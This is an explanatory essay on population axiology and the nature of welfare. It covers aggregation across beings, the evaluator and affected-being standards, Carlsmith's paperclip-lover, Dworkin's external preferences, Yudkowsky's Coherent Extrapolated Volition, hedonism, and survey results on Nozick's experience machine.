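# What makes a long-run outcome good: preferences, welfare and adding up across beings

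## The question and three example futures

Axiology is the part of ethics that ranks states of affairs from better to worse. Many everyday comparisons involve a fixed group of people, as when a hospital decides which of its patients to treat first. Long-run futures, however, differ in how many beings ever live, who they are and what they are like. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that a settled view about fixed groups leaves these larger comparisons open. For example, the view that more welfare is better when the group of people is fixed doesn't determine whether a larger group with less welfare per person is better or worse than a smaller group with more per person.

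The answer could matter a good deal in practice. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a rich and peaceful future, in which everyone gets most of what they want for themselves, could fall far short of what humanity might have achieved. Two of the many ways it lists for this to happen are mistakes about how to rank futures: a wrong view of how population size affects a future's value, and a wrong view of what makes a life go well.

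### Outcomes, and what anyone ought to do

An outcome is a whole way the world could go, including who lives in it and how they fare. McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, works with entire world-histories, "past, present and future", and Greaves likewise includes everything from the remote past to the remote future. An outcome is a history rather than a snapshot because people who have died still belong to it, as do people who will be born in ten thousand years. If someone kills an unhappy man, the outcome still includes him, but with a shorter life.

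Ranking outcomes does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do. In *Modern utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Broome imagines police who hold a man they know to be innocent, while the public believes he committed a terrible crime. Unless the police punish him, riots will kill many people. Someone can agree that the riots would be the worse outcome and still think it would be wrong for the police to punish him. Consequentialism is the view that one should always do the act with the best consequences. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing one innocent person to prevent the killing of five, are wrong even when they would have the best consequences.

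Under uncertainty, what someone ought to do can also differ from what would turn out best. McCarthy retells Frank Jackson's example of a doctor treating a minor complaint. Drug A would partly cure it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Only B or C can bring about the best outcome, a complete cure, yet on the obvious view the doctor ought to prescribe A.

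A few philosophers, including Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, doubt that ethics should talk of better and worse outcomes at all. Greaves thinks no plausible theory can avoid such talk entirely, since even a theory full of constraints on action must leave some room for considerations of overall good. *Week 3*, a set of Oxford class notes on population ethics, points out that the doubters' principles must still imply that we ought to bring about a blissful world rather than a hellish or mediocre one, even when the worlds have no inhabitants in common. The doubters can easily explain why we should avoid the hellish world, since its people would have a complaint. But people with mediocre, tolerable lives would have no obvious complaint, because they would otherwise never have lived. In that case, it is hard to see why we ought to choose the blissful world except that it is better.

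### Welfare, preference and utility

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the being who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value. A Vermeer's serenity is good, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for those who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. Welfare can also be negative. For a person in terrible agony that will never end, life is worse than no life at all. We can assess welfare at a moment or over a whole life, and work on population nearly always uses lifetime welfare.

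G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" has no meaning of its own. He thought that calling a pleasure good for someone can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that the person gets it. The encyclopedia's reply is that Moore assumes what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value. That reply seems right, and it matters because without the notion of "good for", nobody could state the view that an outcome is good because of how things are for the beings in it.

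A being has a preference when it wants one thing to be the case more than another. The preference is satisfied when that thing is the case, whether or not the being feels or knows it. If a woman wants her brother to have survived a shipwreck, her preference is satisfied if he is alive on some island, even while she mourns him. Philosophers dispute whether this kind of satisfaction benefits anyone. Preferring something also does not make it better. Hume claimed that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, but McCarthy observes that the destruction is still not better, even for the person who prefers it.

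Economists use "utility" in two senses, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames the double use for a string of mistakes. Sometimes a person's utility means her welfare. Officially, it means the value of a function that represents her preferences, so one thing has more utility for her than another if and only if she prefers it. If a mother prefers to give a kidney to her son, the donation has higher utility for her by the official definition, but we can't infer whether it makes her own life go better. It is safer to use "utility" for a number that represents a ranking and "welfare" for how well a life goes.

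### What the numbers mean

Numbers can carry more or less information. Take three outcomes, x, y and z, with x the best and z the worst. McCarthy gives two sets of numbers for them:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Both u and v put the outcomes in the right order, and an ordinal scale represents only order, so on that scale neither set is better than the other. But they give y very different values, 0.9 on u and 0.1 on v. This matters when the choice is between y for certain and an even chance of x or z. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 on either set, so the certainty of y is better on u and the gamble is better on v.

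A cardinal scale settles such matters because it also lets us compare the sizes of differences. Temperature is the usual analogy. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are from 68 to 104 and from 50 to 68. The claim that 40 degrees is "twice" 20 degrees does not hold in Fahrenheit, because the two scales put zero at different temperatures. In general, if u is a cardinal measure, then au + b is an equally good one for any positive a and any b.

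This is not quite enough to compare populations of different sizes. If two people have welfare 5 each and three people have welfare 3 each, the sums are 10 and 9, so the pair has the higher total. A merely cardinal scale allows us to move the zero by adding 3 to every figure. The sums then become 16 and 18, and the trio has the higher total. If the groups were the same size, the shift would add the same amount to each sum and leave the ranking unchanged. Adding up welfare across groups of different sizes therefore requires a meaningful zero, and the usual choice, as Greaves says, is the point at which a life becomes worth living. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it.

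Finding that point in real lives is harder than defining it. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) tries to place it on the 0 to 10 scale people use to report how satisfied they are with life. If the neutral point is 5, the midpoint between satisfied and dissatisfied, then the life of everyone who answers 4 counts as bad, which looks too harsh. If it is 0, no life can be bad, not even one of constant agony, because the scale doesn't go below 0. Any particular figure in between is arguably ad hoc.

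### From lives to outcomes

Welfarism is the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the beings in it. In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) stresses that this view commits its holders to very little. Utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of welfare, but other welfarists may judge it by the welfare of the worst-off person, or by some other function of welfare. Suppose one outcome gives two people welfare of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first has the larger sum, 10 rather than 8, but the worst-off person does better in the second. Combining the welfare of many beings into one judgement about the outcome is called aggregation.

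Welfarism excludes some considerations, such as desert. If a punishment benefits nobody, a welfarist cannot say that it makes the world better because the criminal deserved it. People who reject welfarism can still use most work in population ethics because, as Greaves explains, it compares outcomes that are assumed not to differ in desert, shared culture and similar factors.

We naturally also want a ranking to be complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Without transitivity, A could be better than B, B better than C and C better than A, so whichever of the three we picked, another would be better.

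Completeness is easier to give up. In a simple example from Sen's lecture, the bare ideal of equal welfare picks out perfect equality but does not rank two unequal distributions until someone adds a further rule. The Oxford notes raise the possibility of deeper gaps, where two populations of different size are not equally good, yet neither is better. If two outcomes are exactly equal, the slightest improvement to one makes it better than the other, but outcomes that cannot be compared may remain so after a slight improvement. If we allow such gaps, there may turn out to be far too many of them.

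### The choices in order

Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* divides the classical doctrine into four principles: one should do what has the best consequences; the goodness of an outcome is its goodness for people (most utilitarians now include animals); that goodness is the total of their welfare; and welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. A person can drop any one of them and keep the rest. The first concerns action and not ranking. The others suggest how to take a definition of a good outcome apart, though they need some additions when the population is not fixed:

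1. Whose standard applies? An outcome might be good because the person judging it wants it to happen, or because of how it is for each being in it.
2. What benefits a being? The main candidates are pleasure, getting what it wants, and goods such as friendship and knowledge.
3. How do different beings compare? Someone has to be able to say that one being is better off, or gains more, than another, and some economists have denied that anyone can.
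4. How does the welfare of many beings combine? One might take the total, the average, the level of the worst off, or something else.
5. Who counts? The hard cases are beings who will exist only if people choose one future and not another.

The order matters because adding two beings' welfare requires a common scale, and building that scale requires some idea of what it measures.

### Small, Large and Designed

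Three imaginary futures make the effect of each choice visible.

| Future | Who lives in it | How they fare |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 billion people | Every life has welfare 80 |
| Large | 1,000 billion people | Every life has welfare 2 |
| Designed | 100 billion artificial or engineered beings | They want only what they already have, so every want is met; they feel almost no pleasure and have no friendship or knowledge |

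The numbers are assumed for illustration. They represent lifetime welfare on a single scale for everyone, where zero is a life neither good nor bad for the one living it. A life at 2 is barely worth living. The population counts include everyone who ever lives in each future but exclude the past, which all three futures share. Welfare is equal within Small and within Large, so that inequality within a future doesn't complicate the comparison.

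Small and Large present a comparison familiar in population ethics, between a modest number of excellent lives and a vast number of lives barely worth living. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some views in population ethics favour large populations with comparatively low welfare, while others can favour smaller populations with higher welfare. Designed is based on a different worry of theirs. The accounts of welfare mostly agree today about how to help people, because money, health and education tend to increase pleasure, satisfied preferences and the other goods all at once. A civilisation able to design minds could separate these goods, and might create beings with all their preferences satisfied but little positive experience.

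The table gives no welfare number for Designed because the accounts of welfare disagree about how much the described facts of these beings' lives are worth. It does give welfare levels for Small and Large. Which of those two is better depends heavily on the rule for combining welfare, and also on who counts, since at least 990 billion of the people in Large would never live if Small came about. The choice of standard can override all of this, because a judge who ranks futures by what she herself wants may put any of the three first, whatever it is like for those who live in it.

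## What the judge wants and what each affected being wants

Suppose Ana wants Large because she loves the idea of a crowded galaxy, while Ben wants Small. Each says that the future they want is better. On the evaluator's standard, "good" means what the speaker wants to happen, so each has said only which future they want more. Both statements can be true, just as Ana can truly say "I am hungry" while Ben truly says "I am not". Their wishes conflict, and they may fight over which future comes about, but they haven't contradicted each other.

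This doesn't fit easily with how people argue. Ana and Ben will probably give each other reasons, and each will think the other has made a mistake. On the evaluator's standard, though, Ana could be wrong only about what she wants. A related view treats "Large is better" as a cheer and not a report. Piller (2014), in *What Is Goodness Good For?*, describes sceptics who think that calling something good is much like calling it "hurrah". On this view too, Ana and Ben don't contradict each other, just as people cheering for opposite teams don't.

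Ideal-observer accounts replace the speaker's wants with those of an imagined judge, so that Ana and Ben are answering the same question. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, the judge knows all the facts, has no special interest in anyone, and is dispassionate and consistent. "Large is better" then means that such a judge would favour Large, and Ana and Ben can't both be right. But this works only if all such judges would agree. If one could favour the larger total of welfare and another the higher average, Ana and Ben would each have an ideal judge on their side and would still not be answering the same question.

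If we describe the judge more fully, we settle the ethical questions in the description itself. Tenenbaum, in *Good and Good For*, quotes John Rawls's complaint about a judge who sympathises with everyone at once. She feels each person's gains and losses as if they were her own, so she accepts a loss to one person for a larger gain to another, just as someone puts up with the dentist now for comfort later. Rawls objected that the loser and the gainer are different people. A judge who was impartial in a different way might refuse the trade.

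Moral realists hold that there is a fact about whether Large is better than Small, whatever anyone wants or would want in ideal conditions. On this view, Ana and Ben do contradict each other, and at least one of them is wrong. Realists then have to explain what kind of fact this is and how anyone could find it out.

### An ethics centred on others

On the affected-being standard, an outcome is good because of how things go for each being in it, so Ana's love of crowded galaxies does not make Large better. A person can accept this standard without being a realist. She may think that "good" only expresses what the speaker wants, and still want other beings to fare well more than she wants anything else.

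Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, starts from a wish to base his ethics as far as possible on the needs and wants of others rather than on his own preferences. He therefore doesn't want to favour people in San Francisco just because he is there, or to treat helping 1,000,000 people as equal to helping 1,000,010 just because the two numbers feel the same to him. He also doesn't want to discourage a way of life because it offends him, or to help people in order to display his virtues.

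His test is whether the people affected would agree with a choice if they fully understood its consequences, so he can go against what they want at the moment. For example, he could support a higher alcohol tax that drinkers dislike because it makes them less likely to become alcoholics. Using some further assumptions and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, he arrives at an ethics that ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of how good they are for each person.

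The motive is attractive, but its appeal doesn't show that people who lack it are wrong. Someone who cares about wilderness for its own sake, for example, has not made a mistake about what other people need. Karnofsky himself doesn't think it would be realistic, or a good idea, to live by other-centred ethics alone. The motive also leaves open what "better for" a being means. He leans towards defining it as what the being would prefer if it were well informed, but his argument would also work if he defined it as pleasure or something else.

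### The paperclip-lover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows why this matters. His example uses two tables, each with a row for every being and a column for every outcome. The numbers in one table show how strongly each being prefers each outcome, and the numbers in the other show how good each outcome is for that being. These numbers can differ, even though the tables look alike and are easy to confuse. The mother who would give her son a kidney, for example, may prefer an outcome that is worse for her.

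Carlsmith gives the example of Clippy, an artificial being who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, though not for her own sake or anyone else's. Suppose a benevolent person could make a thousand paperclips on a planet that Clippy will never see. Making them is a kindness to Clippy if benevolence means satisfying her preferences. But if it means improving her welfare, and welfare is something like pleasure or friendship, the paperclips do nothing for her. It would then be kinder to give her a pleasant afternoon, even though she would prefer one more box of paperclips.

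Serving welfare in this way can look like imposing one's will. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to do him a favour and can either buy him a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia. He wants the utopia, even though he would never see it, and he'd be angry to get the cruise. In another of his cases, an altruist can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give nine units to Sally alone. The even split has the larger sum, 10 against 9. But both Sally and Bob mostly want pleasure for Sally, and would still want this after careful reflection, so an altruist who chooses the even split is the only one of the three who prefers it.

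Satisfying preferences has its own problems. Carlsmith feels some sympathy for a Clippy who is conscious and hopes for more paperclips, but less when he imagines an unconscious factory that turns everything it owns into paperclips. Yet if preferences are what matter, and an unconscious system can have them, it is hard to see why consciousness should matter. A very loose notion of preference would apply even to thermostats and forest fires. And if enough beings in distant star systems loved paperclips, the best way to satisfy preferences overall would be to build paperclip factories instead of saving human lives.

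Carlsmith concludes that accepting some imposition is less bad. An altruist offers her own idea of a good life to those who want it, though he thinks she should lean heavily towards helping others on their own terms. If there are no facts about welfare beyond what people value, this brings back part of the evaluator's standard, because the altruist looks only at how things are for others but uses her own values to judge what counts as doing well. A realist about welfare can deny this, because she thinks the altruist is trying to discover what is good for Clippy, not choosing it.

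### Good, and good for whom

So far, every candidate for a good outcome has been good for someone, or at least wanted by someone. G. E. Moore thought an outcome could be good without being either. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets. The other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. If he was right, two versions of Small could differ in value just because a planet that nobody ever visits has canyons in one version and rubble in the other. On the affected-being standard, they are equally good.

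We can't consider the example without picturing the two worlds, so our reaction to what we picture may affect our judgement. Moore had moved away from his verdict by 1912. Tenenbaum points out that even people who believe in the value of unobservable beauty can hardly deny that many things are good because they are good for someone. Things other than beauty may also be good without benefiting anyone. Piller cites W. D. Ross's 1930 list of goods, which includes pleasure for the virtuous and pain for the vicious. The pain is presumably not good for the vicious, and it need not help anyone else.

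Peter Geach attacked plain "good" from another direction in 1956. He argued that nothing is just good or bad, only good or bad as a thing of some kind, such as a car, a strawberry or a poker player. What makes a strawberry good has nothing to do with what makes a poker player good, and a good poker player need not be a good human being. Geach's argument threatens axiology because we know roughly what a car is for, but it is not clear that a whole history of the world is for anything.

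Piller replies that many of Geach's examples depend on what is good for people. Good weather is good because people enjoy it, not because it is good as weather. A good car serves the interests of people who want or need cars, and a good strawberry serves the interests of people who want strawberries. So "good for" is the more basic notion, and a good outcome can be one that is good for those in it.

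This can't be right if, as Moore claimed, "good for me" has no meaning of its own. Piller answers him with the example of a competition. If the judges give you the prize, that is good for you and bad for me. On Moore's analysis, either your winning is good, so I ought to aim at it too, or it is good that someone wins, so each of us need only ensure that somebody gets the prize. Neither describes what two rivals want, but we can describe it easily if one event can be good for one person and bad for another.

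But taking "good for" as basic makes it harder to compare outcomes when people's interests conflict. In 1977 John Taurek imagined a case in which we can save either one person or five others. We might tell the one that it would be worse if the five died. He can reply that it would be worse for each of them, but that his own death would be worse for him, and ask for whom the five deaths would be worse overall. Taurek thought we should give everyone an equal chance of being saved. Piller rejects that conclusion but shares Taurek's suspicion of adding up across people. He endorses a weaker principle, that an outcome is better if it is better for some and worse for nobody.

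This principle leaves many outcomes unranked. If we lower one person in Small from 80 to 79 and change nothing else, the result is worse. If we raise half the people to 90 and lower the other half to 79, the principle gives no ranking, although five billion people gain 10 units and five billion lose only one. To rank such outcomes by how they are for each being, we have to add a rule for weighing one being's gain against another's loss.

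Tenenbaum reverses Piller's order and treats plain "good" as basic. He defines what is good for someone, roughly, as what persistently appears good from that person's point of view. He wants to account for cases like that of Teresa, who gives up a lucrative music career to help the poor and breaks several bones rescuing children from a cave. What she did was good, but it would be absurd to tell her, as she lies in pain, that things could hardly be going better for her. Piller objects that eating broccoli or giving up smoking can be good for me without appearing good to me. That seems a serious problem for Tenenbaum's definition, though his cases still show that what is good overall can be bad for the person who brings it about.

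### Wants about other people

Teresa's case is also awkward for anyone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants. She wanted to save the children more than she wanted her career, and she saved them. If her welfare depends only on how far she gets what she wants, she made no sacrifice.

Wants like hers are common. Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that parents who make great sacrifices for their children do it mainly for the children's happiness, not for the pleasure of helping. Baron (1996) gives a smaller example in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*. If you like the composer Berlioz and I hate his music, I can still satisfy one of my values by giving you a recording of it.

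Such wants blur the difference between the two standards. Suppose we judge an outcome by how good it is for each being, and judge how good it is for a being by whether the being gets what it wants. Ana wants a crowded galaxy. If Large comes about long after her death, her want is satisfied, and that counts in Large's favour. We are then treating Large as a benefit to her because it matches her opinion about the best future, although nothing in her life has changed. This makes every affected being a judge, since we are counting their wishes about the world.

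Harsanyi distinguished between a person's personal and ethical preferences. Her personal preferences normally guide her, and they give more weight to her own interests and those of her family and friends than to the interests of strangers. Her ethical preferences are the ones she would have if she thought she had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes, values and circumstances. For example, a landowner with 99 tenants may personally oppose a tax that would take money from her and benefit them. She might well favour the tax if she imagined having an equal chance of being any of the 100 people.

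For Harsanyi, personal preferences are the inputs, and ethical preferences are judgements about how to combine them. Treating ethical preferences as inputs too risks circularity. If every resident of a town wanted only whatever is best overall, and what is best overall depended only on what the residents wanted, nothing would determine what is best. Baron similarly says that one person's altruistic values depend on another's self-interested values; for example, I can give you the Berlioz recording only because you want it for yourself.

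### The loop between two friends

Leaving ethical preferences out doesn't remove the problem, because Harsanyi's personal preferences still include love for family and friends. The trouble shows up in a simple model. Let g₁ and g₂ be how well two friends' own lives go, apart from their concern for each other. Each friend's utility, U₁ or U₂, is her own good plus k times the utility of the other:

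U₁ = g₁ + kU₂

U₂ = g₂ + kU₁

If the two friends' own goods are 10 and 0, and k = 0.5, then U₁ = 13⅓ and U₂ = 6⅔. These add up to 20, although the two lives contain only 10 units of good between them. The extra 10 arises because the first friend's 10 adds 5 to the second's total, which adds 2.5 to the first's, which adds 1.25 to the second's, and so on. In general, adding the two equations gives a total of (g₁ + g₂)/(1 − k).

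| k | Total utility when the own goods are 10 and 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 | no solution |

At k = 1, each friend cares about the other's utility as much as her own good. The equations become U₁ = 10 + U₂ and U₂ = U₁, so U₁ would have to be 10 more than itself.

The inflated total could change decisions. Suppose we can give a benefit worth 6 to one of the friends (with k = 0.5) or a benefit worth 10 to a hermit whom nobody cares about. Helping the friend adds 12 to total utility, while helping the hermit adds only 10. The hermit loses out because he has no friends, even though he would gain more.

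We can break the loop by letting each friend care about the other's own good and not about the other's utility. The equations then have a solution for every k, but with k = 0.5 the total is still 15. The total is 10 only if we add up each friend's own good and leave out their concern for each other. We still count the pleasure people take in each other's success, because it is part of their own good. If the second friend is delighted by the first one's good fortune, her delight belongs in g₂. Sen draws a similar line between sympathy, where another person's fortunes affect how we feel, and commitment, where we care about something whether or not it affects us.

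### Hostile wants and double counting

Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, made a version of the hermit's complaint against utilitarianism. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) sets out Dworkin's argument and the replies to it. Dworkin calls a preference personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is about who else should have them. Harsanyi's personal preferences are broader, since they include care for friends. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one.

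Dworkin argues that utilitarians should count only personal preferences, which are about what a person gets himself, and not external preferences, which are about what others get. He thinks utilitarianism is attractive because it treats everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on how much others like him or approve of his way of life. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting. His objection applies to kind wishes as well as cruel ones, since a man who is pleased when anyone succeeds, but more pleased when the person is white, also has an external preference.

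H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences looks like undercounting, since it ignores something people want. C. Edwin Baker called it "half counting". Chang agrees that Dworkin's phrase "double counting" begs the question, because counting an external preference is counting twice only if we have already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it. The loop gives the charge of double counting a clearer sense, at least for concern about other people's utility, because the same 10 units of good enter the total repeatedly.

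Dworkin has another argument for cases of contempt. A Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences have equal weight, so according to Dworkin they cannot be neutral about a preference that denies this. Chang objects that this argument would also exclude preferences that come from decent rival theories, such as Rawls's theory of justice. A utilitarian can also think a theory false and still count its followers' wishes. But she is then partly counting opinions, and may have to make some people worse off to satisfy political views she rejects.

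R. M. Hare defended counting every desire. He accepted that if the Nazis' desire were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused, it ought to be satisfied, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazis had desires that intense. Chang answers that the desires need not be intense if enough people have them, as might happen in a long-run future. Suppose almost everyone in Large faintly wishes for a despised group of one million people to suffer. If satisfying that wish is worth a thousandth of a unit of welfare to each of them, it adds about 1 billion units, while a loss of 100 units per victim subtracts only 100 million. Giving hostile wishes a hundredth of their normal weight would reverse the result, but a population a hundred times larger would reverse it again. As Chang observes, only excluding such wishes altogether removes the problem.

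In an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games in which some players are willing to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. Harsanyi argued that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice.

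The obvious objection to excluding sadistic preferences is that it is arbitrary. Carlsmith imagines huge numbers of distant sadists who want there to be suffering in a patch of desert they will never see. He compares them with distant paperclip-lovers who want the same patch turned into paperclips, against the wishes of one determined conservationist. In both cases, many distant preferences conflict with a strong local one. If we exclude the sadists but count the paperclip-lovers, we must be relying on something besides the fact that they have preferences. Harsanyi could agree, since goodwill was his reason for counting preferences in the first place. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the judge's attitude part of the test for which preferences count. It also leaves him with difficult lines to draw, since a poor man who resents his landlord's wealth may be envious or may have a just complaint.

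We could avoid these decisions by ignoring wants about other people and counting only how each being's own life goes. The faraway sadists then gain nothing, because they never learn what happens in the desert. But a sadist who watches and enjoys it still gains, if pleasure is part of welfare. J. J. C. Smart accepted that no pleasure is bad in itself, and explained our disgust at sadists by the harm they always do. Sen compared a society where the government taxes a rich person to help a poorer one with a society where the government lets one person torture another for fun. He assumed that each person has the same utility in both, so a welfarist must rank the two societies equally. Sen took this as a reason to reject welfarism.

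Sen and Williams give a milder case in which the source of a want seems to matter. Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, and he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They argue that the greater strength of the second wish doesn't make it more important than the first, because what A reads is his own business and what B reads is hers. Their argument depends on rights rather than on how well either life goes.

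### Humanity's wishes, idealised

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a goal for a very powerful AI. Roughly, the AI would act on what humanity would wish if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, so far as our wishes then agreed. The idea is simple for one person. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, we should give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. For humanity, the AI would have to work out how billions of people's wishes would develop and where they would converge.

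The proposal is an idealised, collective version of the evaluator's standard. It resembles an ideal-observer account in which the observer is all of us, better informed but not guaranteed to be impartial. People's wishes about strangers, animals and distant galaxies would count alongside their wishes for themselves, so people would again be polled as judges. Yudkowsky hoped that greater knowledge and the need for agreement would filter out much hatred and error. But a spiteful wish that nearly everyone still held after reflection would remain unless some further rule excluded it.

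The result could still be an affected-being standard, since the AI would aim for every being to fare well on its own terms if humanity, on reflection, wanted that. But it would do so because we wanted it, not because of how things are for those beings. The 100 billion inhabitants of Designed are not part of present-day humanity, so they would have no say in whether their future was good, and their welfare would matter only as far as we, better informed, wanted it to.

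## What makes a life go well

Pleasure, friendship and getting what one wants usually go together, so it is hard to tell from ordinary lives which of them makes a life good. Philosophers therefore imagine lives that have one without the others. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the rival accounts of welfare into three kinds, and most later writers have kept his division. Hedonists think welfare is pleasure. Preference theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

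### Hedonism

On hedonism, a life's welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Pleasure here includes the enjoyment of a novel or a friend's company as well as food and sex. The simplest way to score a life is to give each moment a number, positive if it is pleasant and negative if it is unpleasant, and then add up the moments. If h(t) is how pleasant a person's experience is at time t, and she lives from time 0 to time T, her welfare is

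W = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

Lifetime welfare is the area under a graph of a person's happiness over time, with any stretch below zero subtracted. Someone who spends 60 years at 2 and 10 years at −3 has a lifetime welfare of 120 − 30, or 90.

It isn't obvious what these numbers measure. Parfit points out that quenching a great thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy don't share any single feeling. He thinks they are all pleasures because we want them while we are having them. Likewise, he thinks pain is bad because we dislike it. People who take certain drugs report that a pain feels the same but no longer bothers them, and we would still call those drugs painkillers. On the view he calls preference-hedonism, one experience is better for a person than another if she prefers having it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment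 than be happily confused. A preference-hedonist can say that Freud chose the better state of mind, although it was less pleasant.

Hedonism is attractive because anyone in severe pain can tell, without an argument, that the pain is bad for them. Severe pain also seems bad for a mouse, which has no plans and little knowledge. Hedonists also avoid the odd result that an event can make someone's life better or worse without ever affecting how she feels.

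If we judge a life by adding up the pleasure in each moment, a barely pleasant life can be better than a superb one if it lasts long enough. Kraut (2024) describes a creature he calls McTaggart's oyster, after the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, which feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure but lives for a very long time. Suppose a superb human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, and the oyster gets one unit a year. The human total is 8,000, so by this measure the oyster has the better life once it has lived more than 8,000 years. A hedonist can accept this, but few of us would choose the oyster's life.

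Nozick, in *The Experience Machine*, objects that adding up happiness also ignores the order in which things happen. A life that gets steadily happier can have the same total happiness as one that gets steadily less happy. Most people would prefer the first life, even if it had somewhat less happiness overall. A hedonist could give extra weight to later years, but then the score would depend on something besides the amount of pleasure.

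### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's best-known objection to the view that only pleasure matters to welfare concerns a machine that can give a person any experience she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. While using it, she floats in a tank and doesn't remember plugging in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which she must decide whether to plug in for the rest of her life. Everyone else can have a machine too, so she needn't stay behind to help others. If the view were right, she would be better off plugging in, but Nozick thought most of us would refuse.

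Even if most people do refuse, it doesn't follow that contact with reality is good for them, since most people may want something that does them no good. The encyclopedia instead treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people refuse because contact with reality is part of a good life. The argument then depends on why people refuse, and psychologists and philosophers have run a series of surveys to find out.

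Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 version of the thought experiment to 79 first-year students, and 66 chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as doubting that the machine would work. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in a machine, then asked whether they would like to unplug. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

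Weijers tried to eliminate people's bias towards the life they already know. In his version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and must now choose one permanently. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Rowland changed the story in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers again asked people to choose for themselves, and told one group that their family and friends had already gone into separate machines.

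| Case | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer | 79 students | 16% |
| Already inside, real life not described | 24 students | 46% |
| Already inside, really a prisoner | 24 students | 87% |
| Already inside, really a rich artist | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, machine more enjoyable | about 80 students | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 online workers | 10% |
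| New offer to oneself | 140 online workers | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends already gone | 101 online workers | 68% |

The Monaco case is the best evidence that people are attached to the life they already know. Caring about either pleasure or reality gives a person a reason to leave for a rich artist's life, yet half the group stayed. The prison case is much weaker evidence, because a person can value reality but not enough to go to prison for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only that 13% chose reality in De Brigard's experiment and doesn't mention the prison, which makes the effect of reversing the question look larger than it was. The groups were also small, with 24 students in each, so the difference between 46% and 50% is one person.

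De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may also refuse the machine because they dislike risk. But keeping the life one has isn't always irrational. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people who unplug would lose their existing relationships. When Smith asked a more varied group in two countries about starting again in reality, 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students in a similar case.

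Weijers's results from the Boris scenario also suggest that the bias explains only part of the refusals. The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in that scenario than in Nozick's. Removing distracting details accounted for about 16 points of the increase, asking about a stranger for 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality for 12.

Rowland's more basic objection is that Boris gets far more pleasure in the machine, so someone who recommends it may still think that reality is good for him, just not good enough to make up for the lost pleasure. A hedonist has to make the stronger claim that reality is worth nothing in itself. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of his 81 respondents chose reality.

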